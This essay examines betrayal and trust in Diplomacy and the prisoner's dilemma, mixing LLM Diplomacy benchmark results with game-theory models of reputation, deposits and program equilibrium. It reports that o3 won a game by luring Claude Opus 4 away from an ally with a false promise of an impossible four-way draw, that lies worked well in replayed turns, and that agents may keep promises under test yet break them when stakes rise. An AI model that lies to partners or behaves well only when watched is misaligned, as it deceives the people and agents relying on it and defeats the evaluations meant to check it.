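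It is a little surprising that the leader seems to have turned hostile first, since in theory the other players have good reason to fear a leader before it turns on them. The prompts may explain part of this. They instruct each model to expand aggressively, and before it writes its orders they add that it must control 18 supply centres and that "nothing else will do". A model that follows these instructions has to take centres from its neighbours, and the nearer it gets to 18, the fewer of them it can spare. A growing model is also likely to be fighting several of the others already, in which case it is accurate to call them enemies.

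Centre counts tend to grow over time, so the ratings can't be used to separate the effect of a large position from that of a late year. The evidence from hostile language is no clearer, because the trend differed between models. Qwen3's messages became more aggressive as games went on, Kimi-K2's started out aggressive and levelled off, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small stayed mild.

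Other models' goodwill may also have held some players back. o3 built large positions while staying on good terms with the others, and the researchers suspected that this made it reluctant to take its allies' centres. When they removed communication to test this, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the benchmark's scale, where a good score is about 40. With communication, the gap was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. This is consistent with o3 being restrained by its promises. But Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from talking, for instance by intimidating weaker models, and the researchers did not report a direct test of whether the two gaps differ.

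### A draw that could not happen

In a June 2025 article for the online publication Every, Duffy described a clearer case of an endgame lie, from earlier games on the same software. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning, and Claude Opus 4 was its ally. o3 persuaded Opus to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which was impossible because one power had to win. o3 later eliminated Opus and won.

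In the human game that Peskov and colleagues recorded, Italy told a similar lie about a five-way draw. An offer to share the result is especially useful late in a game because it gives the other player a reason to stop guarding against a stab. A draw was possible in the human game, but Opus could have learned from the rules that o3's offer was worthless, so its mistake was partly a failure to understand how the game ended.

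This anecdote shows that a model can fail to see what an ally stands to gain at the end, even when explicitly told in its prompt that only 18 centres count. A single case from a game that its organisers found entertaining isn't enough to show that models usually lie in this way.

How models talk may matter as well as whether they keep their promises. Li and colleagues labelled the tactics in human players' messages and compared them with those of language models. The models' tactics differed from people's, but further training could bring them closer. The labels describe how a message tries to persuade, not whether the sender kept its word. People also lie and stab, so a model that negotiates more like a person won't necessarily be a more reliable ally.

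All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. As with the prisoner's dilemma results, we can infer little about later models from these rates.

### Changing only the last year

The same software could be used to test whether the deadline itself affects betrayal. Its prompts include the year after which the game ends, and it can replay a single turn from a saved position many times. The researchers ran between 30 and 120 replays in their experiments, and 120 replays with a small model cost under $10. They used this method to compare ways of persuading hostile powers in the game year 1920, and found that lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness.

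A researcher could save a position from 1907 in which France and Germany are allies and Germany has left its border open, then replay it many times, telling the models in some replays that the game ends after 1907 and in others that it ends after 1925. The board, the earlier messages and the opponents would be identical. If France attacked more often when the end was near, the deadline would be the cause. Repeating the test with Germany reduced to one army would show how much Germany's weakness adds.

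The prompt's goal of 18 centres would have to change first, because it gives a model with nine centres in the final fall turn no stated reason to take a tenth.

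## Reputation across games and agents that meet once

The victim of a stab on the final fall turn can't retaliate within the game. The attacker may still suffer for it in later games, if the victim remembers the stab or tells other people. Some Diplomacy communities forbid this kind of retaliation, while players in others expect it. Artificial agents that deal with each other only once have no next game, so they need some other reason to keep a promise.

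### Sites that seal off each game

Backstabbr, an online Diplomacy site, describes lying to an ally and breaking a promise as fair play in its *Site Rules* (last updated August 2026). The rules also forbid players to carry a grudge from one game into another, or to ally because of a relationship outside the game. webDiplomacy's *Rulebook* bars players from joining a game with a fixed intention to ally with or attack someone from an earlier one, and from making deals based on anything outside the game. In anonymous games, webDiplomacy tournament players may not discuss each other's identities.

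*The Ethics of Diplomacy* (2020), a series of blog posts, argues that players should keep each game separate from every other. They break this rule if they take revenge in one game for a stab in another, target or befriend the same person whenever they meet, or trade favours between two games running at once.

Banning favours between games makes it harder for allies to trust each other. Benoit and Krishna showed that players can cooperate up to a known last round if they still have something to lose afterwards. If Germany could offer France help in a second game in return for loyalty on the last turn of the first, France would have a reason not to attack Germany. But the ban protects the other five players in the second game, who would otherwise face an alliance they had no chance to prevent.

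Players have tried to build such alliances. Agar's *Meta-Gaming and Diplomacy* describes the Karma League of the early 1970s, whose members promised never to break an agreement with one another in any game. Only members knew who else belonged. Other players condemned the League, and it lost much of its purpose when somebody infiltrated it and published its members' names.

Tournaments have adopted similar bans. At the fourth world championship, some French players helped compatriots win outright simply because of their nationality. The European Diplomacy Association then wrote an ethics oath, which forbids players to take revenge in one game for a stab in another or to trade favours between games. François Rivasseau, who chaired the next world championship, reported that announcing the oath had been enough to stop players from acting as a group. This is weak evidence, because it is one organiser's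 comparison of two events.

No rule can stop a player from quietly attacking somebody over a stab in an earlier game. Agar calls this "internal" meta-gaming and considers it human nature and impossible to detect. The bans therefore work better against agreements, which leave messages behind, than against players acting on what they remember.

### Circuits where players remember

People who travel to tournaments meet the same opponents for years. In *World Diplomacy Championship 2017 Recap* (Huys, 2017), a collection of comments on that year's final, Andrew Goff, an observer, argued that players are more willing to trust each other over a sensitive border province when they expect to meet again. He thought this should make face-to-face tournaments different from games by email, but added that no statistics supported the theory.

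The final offers only weak support. Marvin Fried, who played France, left three approaches to his home centres uncovered in spring 1901. He put the chance of an attack at 40% from England, 30% from Germany and 20% from Italy, but none came. Yet he had never played against the English and Italian players, and had met the German player only once, when they were on opposite sides of the board. He thought his neighbours held back because nobody wanted to look aggressive or grow too fast.

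Past games affected how Fried saw his prospects. He wrote that a little meta-gaming is almost a requirement in tournaments, and regretted that the finalists he knew were on the other side of the map. One was Chris Brand. The two had carried out a Key Lepanto in an earlier round, and neither had stabbed the other. Austria often refuses that plan, so a reputation for honouring it can help a player persuade the next Austria to agree.

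Ohlman, in *True Blue*, recommends building such a record deliberately. A "True Blue" player never does what they have expressly promised not to do, but may leave an alliance, make agreements for a single turn, or surprise an ally who assumed too much. Ohlman imagines another player who must choose between two neighbours three times: at the opening, in the middle of the game when their information conflicts, and near the end when he must leave himself open to one of them. Each time, Ohlman expects him to choose the neighbour who has always kept their word. Ohlman thinks being trusted in this way is worth more than the gains from one big stab, but offers no results to support the claim and admits to not having a great record as a player.

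A good reputation also makes a late stab easier, as Thomas Haver found when he stabbed Brand for the 2014 world title. *The Ethics of Diplomacy* suggests that many players who swear they never stab are building a reputation to use in later games. Their behavior fits the Kreps model, extended over a career. An ally can't easily distinguish them from Ohlman's sincere player, because both keep their promises until the moment when breaking one would gain them the most.

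A reputation can also hurt a player who never breaks an explicit promise. In *How often do games draw?*, a player warned against regularly squeezing small allies out of draws. Small powers that expect this treatment may throw later games to the leader, so a player who gains a few points in one draw can lose more over many games.

### Whether a stab should count in the next game

Players disagree about whether reputation should carry over between games of Diplomacy. A commenter on *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* quoted a player known as Valamir, who believes the game is meant to show the harm in using up trust carelessly. On this view, a ruthless move that wins today should reduce a player's chance of winning later. Others in the discussion wanted each game to be a separate contest.

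They also disagreed about contracts enforced from outside the game, such as the role-playing oath that bound England and France. One objected that if these were legitimate, players could pay each other cash for cooperation, which would ruin the game. Another replied that in repeated play everyone else would learn to attack the two sworn allies first. A third pointed out that online opponents are usually different each time, so the others would never get the chance to learn this.

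Agar sees no logical middle ground, and asks why a £5 note is not an acceptable bribe if buying an ally a drink is. But players can draw a workable line between refusing to trust somebody and setting out to punish them. Keeping an army at home because a neighbour has a record of stabbing is a defence against a likely move in the present game, while throwing the game to that neighbour's rival is revenge for an earlier one. DeepMind's negotiating agents showed a similar difference within a game, where refusing further contracts deterred betrayal less well than trying to make the betrayer lose.

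Some players accept caution toward someone who stabbed in an earlier game, but not revenge. Under this norm, opponents leave fewer borders undefended against the stabber, but nobody sacrifices their own position to punish them. A stab on the last turn therefore hurts a player's prospects in the next game more than it would if players had to ignore past games, but less than if they accepted open revenge. This effect depends on the next opponents knowing about the stab.

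### How much the next partner has to know

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the continuation probability is still w, but every player has a new partner in each round. Each later partner knows about a past defection with probability m. Partners defect if they know about it and cooperate otherwise.

An honest player earns 3 in every round. A cheat who defects in every round earns 1 from a partner who knows and 5 from a partner who doesn't, so the average later payoff is

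m × 1 + (1 − m) × 5 = 5 − 4m.

The cheat therefore loses 3 − (5 − 4m), or 4m − 2, in each later round. The immediate gain is 2, and the expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w). Honesty pays when

2 ≤ w/(1 − w) × (4m − 2).

This simplifies to w × m ≥ 1/2, meaning that the chance of another round multiplied by the chance that the next partner knows must be at least one-half.

| Chance that a later partner knows (m) | Cheat's average payoff in later rounds | Continuation probability needed for honesty |
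|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or less | 3.0 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

If all the strangers a player will meet later know that the player cheated, the prospect of meeting them deters cheating as well as the prospect of meeting the victim again. If half of them or fewer know, cheating is the better choice no matter how many more rounds the player expects, because a cheat scores at least as much as an honest player even in later rounds.

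Gossip can also be wrong. Suppose m is 0.75, but one partner in ten defects against an honest player, wrongly believing that the player has cheated. An honest player who keeps cooperating then averages 2.7 points a round instead of 3. The loss from cheating falls from 1 point a round to 0.7, and the continuation probability needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.67 to 0.74.

Players on a tournament circuit talk between rounds, so future opponents may well hear about a betrayal. In an anonymous online game the chance of that is close to zero, so a player who betrays an ally on the last turn has almost nothing to fear from future opponents.

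### Enforcement without names

Strangers can sometimes enforce honesty without knowing who cheated. In 1992, Michihiro Kandori proved this for players who meet at random and can't recognise one another. Each player cooperates until someone defects against them, then defects against everyone. Wolitzky (2022) calls these contagion strategies in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory. Defection spreads from victim to victim until cooperation collapses, and the original cheat suffers along with everyone else.

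The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so in a group of 1,000 the cheat still meets mostly trusting partners for about ten rounds. By a rough calculation with the payoffs above, deterring cheating requires a continuation probability of about 0.93 in a group of 1,000 and 0.965 in a group of a million. Making the group a thousand times larger gives the cheat only about ten more rounds with mostly trusting partners, so contagion can deter cheating even in large groups if the players are patient enough.

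Patient victims are a problem for this theory because they may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the collapse. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solves this problem. In one version, everyone occasionally starts cooperating again after a public random signal. This makes the punishment milder, so victims are willing to carry it out, and cooperation can survive a small number of mistakes.

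Cooperation is much less likely to survive if some people always cheat. If each person in a group of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of always cheating, the group has a 63% chance of containing at least one such person. Wolitzky reports that he and Takuo Sugaya proved a general result: if every player has the same fixed chance of being a habitual defector, however small, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous group fall close to those of universal defection. This holds no matter how patient the players are.

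Recognising other players doesn't solve the problem either when the group is large compared with the number of rounds a player expects to play. To check on everybody, a player who sees only one partner's behaviour in each round would need about as many rounds as there are members. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that gossip can restore cooperation if partners tell each other what they think of everybody else. Small groups can use the simpler threat of excluding or punishing a cheat, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, call a powerful means of supporting cooperation when members see one another's behaviour accurately.

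Online markets replace gossip with a central record. On eBay, a cheated buyer can leave a bad rating that puts off the seller's later customers. But people may have reasons to leave inaccurate ratings. Wolitzky describes research showing that in 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers often rated buyers soon after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. Buyers who feared retaliation had a reason to keep quiet. In 2008, eBay switched to a system that rated only sellers.

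### The price of a new name

A record of past behavior is useless if a cheat can drop it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied communities whose members can easily return under a new name. They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members.

Suppose a newcomer has to cooperate in their first round while an established partner defects, so the newcomer scores 0 instead of 3. A member who cheats gains 2 points, returns under a new name and loses 3 points in the next round, which happens with probability w. Cheating brings no net gain when 3w is at least 2, so w must be at least two-thirds. Without these dues, the cheat would lose nothing by returning under a new name, and no value of w would deter cheating.

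Honest newcomers lose the same 3 points, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Accidental defections make this worse. A community can't punish an established member more harshly than it treats newcomers, since the member could leave and start again as one, so it has to treat newcomers badly enough to deter cheating. Wolitzky reports that when accidental defections are possible, this limits how well the community can do, however patient its members are.

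Diplomacy sites instead try to make it hard for players to get new names. Backstabbr and webDiplomacy allow one account per person. Backstabbr analyses players' devices, browsers and networks to find duplicate accounts, and a person reviews each suspected duplicate before the site acts. This method would be harder to apply to artificial agents, because one company's servers may run thousands of separate agents, and one agent may move between servers.

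### Contracts and deposits

When two agents don't expect to meet again and nobody else will hear what happened, neither retaliation nor reputation can deter a defection. A language model that plays one game of Diplomacy and then keeps no memory of it is in this position on the final turn. Cooperation then depends on changing the payoffs, revealing the other agent's choice, or relying on what kind of agent the other one is.

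A binding contract removes the option to break an agreement, as it did for DeepMind's first negotiating agents. Some competitions for Diplomacy programs also forbid reneging. This works where one system controls every legal action. Elsewhere, someone has to check what the agents did and impose a penalty. Agar retells a story about a solicitor who sent another player £10 for agreed cooperation and threatened to sue if he backed out. The threat was probably a joke, but enforcing it would have required a court willing to decide whether the player had kept the agreement.

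Contracts also enforce only what they specify. It is easy to check whether a player supported a move from Belgium to Ruhr, but hard to check whether they were a good ally until 1908. A contract that benefits both signatories may harm everybody else, as an unbreakable alliance between two players would harm the other five.

A deposit leaves an agent free to defect but penalizes it for doing so. Suppose each agent gives D points to a neutral third party, who returns them only if the agent cooperates. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 − D points and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 − D and cooperating earns 0. Any deposit above 2 points makes cooperation the better choice in both cases, even if the agents never meet again.

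The deposit has to be larger if the third party can miss a defection. If it catches only half of them, D has to exceed 4, which is more than either agent earns by cooperating. The gain from defecting can also outgrow what an agent is able to deposit. Under draw-size scoring, a player in a three-way draw gets a third of the points. A stab that wins the game gains the other two-thirds, so the deposit would have to be worth twice what the player expects from staying loyal.

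Who holds the money also matters. According to Agar, the British player John Boocock demanded a surety for good behaviour from the players next to him. A neighbour who holds the deposit gains by claiming that the other side broke the agreement. Real deposits therefore need a holder with no stake in the dispute and a reputation of its own.

### Borrowing somebody else's future

An agent that meets a partner only once may belong to a company that will stay in business. If partners record the company's name, a broken promise can lose the company later business, so it has a reason to build agents that keep their word. The single encounter between agents then becomes part of a repeated game between their owners.

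An agent without a record could also have someone vouch for it. Wolitzky describes a study of informal lending in two shantytown communities in Lima, Peru, by Dean Karlan and colleagues. In their model, a borrower who fails to repay loses the relationships that connect them to the lender, so the weakest relationship in the chain limits how much they can credibly promise. If the borrower's friendship with a go-between is worth 10 and the go-between's friendship with the lender is worth 4, the borrower can promise 4. A separate chain worth 3 would raise this to 7. The researchers asked residents how much time they spent together and whom they had borrowed from, and found that the weakest link largely determined how much a chain mattered.

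For two agents, the go-between might be a marketplace that deals regularly with both owners. Its backing would be credible only up to the value of its relationship with each owner. It could threaten to exclude an owner it could easily replace, but an owner who brought in much of its business could probably get away with more betrayal.

These arrangements still have a last round. A company about to close or withdraw a product has less reason to protect its reputation, just like a Diplomacy player at their last tournament.

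### Reading each other's code

Software agents can commit to an action in a way that people can't, because one agent may be able to read another's program before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) develops this idea. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that receives the other's program as input. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

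Each program checks the other and cooperates only if they match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single meeting with no outside enforcer.

The rule is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would defect against each other. Each side also has to know that the program it read is the one that will run. A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights and on a prompt, and nobody can reliably work out from the weights alone whether the model will keep a particular promise. One agent could run a copy of the other and observe its choices, but only with the same weights and prompt.

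One-sided access could harm an agent that others can read but that can't read them, because it reveals its next move without getting a guarantee in return. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator profited from knowing what its contract partners were about to do.

### A disposition to keep promises

Some people keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. In *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, Scott Alexander describes playing Italy in a variant where a religious friend played neighboring India. Alexander asked the friend to swear in the name of God not to attack. The friend swore, and both moved their forces away from the border. Alexander planned to seek him out as an ally in future games, so the friend gained an advantage from his scruples.

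The same arrangement could work between agents if one of them had been trained to keep its promises and the other knew it. How sure the other has to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose an agent gets 1 point if it stays out of a deal. If it trusts its partner, it gets 3 points if the partner is honest and 0 if not. Trusting is better when the chance of honesty is above one-third. If the agent would instead lose 7 points when betrayed, the chance has to be above 80%. A player who leaves a border undefended in 1908 may be closer to the second case.

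Alexander says he could trust certain people because he had discussed morality with them when they had no reason to lie. Evidence about an agent is harder to interpret, because the agent might keep every promise in a test and break one when the stakes are higher, much as DeepMind's Learned Deviator waited for the best moment to break an agreement. A test of promise-keeping would have to include cases where breaking the promise is safe and very profitable.

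An honest agent can also attract exploitation if it keeps its word to partners who don't keep theirs. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with short matches, GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. Keeping promises is less risky when they depend on the other side's conduct, or when the agent can refuse to deal with partners it doesn't trust.

### Whether copies share a reputation

Many agents may be copies of one model, and these copies could share a reputation even if each meets its partner only once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each making one deal with a different stranger, and one copy defects and gains 2 points. Each of the other 999 partners hears about it with probability m and, if so, defects in response, and the copy it deals with loses up to 2 points. At the full 2 points, the expected total loss is about 2,000m, so the first defection is a net loss for the company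 if m is above about 0.001. A single agent with no later partners would gain from defecting at any value of m.

It is reasonable to judge the copies together because they have the same weights, so one copy's behaviour is evidence of what another would do in the same situation. This evidence is much stronger than what one Diplomacy player's stab provides about another player.

But the copy that defects doesn't itself lose those 2,000 points, so it still gets a higher payoff by defecting unless its training or instructions make it care about the other copies or the company. Copies may also have different prompts, and a company can change the model. In the last rounds of Affonso's games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated far more often than Sonnet 4.5, so a partner could have predicted little about either from the name "Sonnet" alone.

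If partners treat a shared reputation only as evidence, one defection in 1,000 deals suggests that the next copy is 99.9% likely to cooperate, so they should keep trusting it. With the payoffs of 3, 1 and 0 above, they should do so even if copies defect in up to two-thirds of their deals. A company could then profit from a few betrayals. A shared reputation deters rare defections only if partners punish them more than the evidence alone justifies, which would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong.

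The claim that copies share a reputation is therefore strongest when partners can verify which model they are dealing with and what instructions it has, and when the company controls the agents and bears the losses. Without verification, a company with a bad record could run its agents under another name.

### Whether one-shot encounters produce defection

Most people defect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, as the theory predicts, but a minority cooperate. Being identifiable can change behaviour. Wolitzky describes an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, in which people gave equally to members of their own ethnic group and to others when the recipient couldn't see who was giving, but substantially more to their own group when the recipient could. The researchers attributed the difference to fear of punishment within the group.

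Language models vary more widely. In the announced final round of Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than half the time. These models had promised nothing, so their choices are only a rough guide to what agents would do after making a promise.

Still, the range matters for an agent deciding whether to trust a stranger. If trusting is the better choice when the partner's chance of cooperating is above one-third, the agent should trust a partner that behaves as Opus 4.6 did in those rounds, but not one that behaves as Gemini 3 Pro did. An agent that relied on an average across models would choose wrongly with one of them.
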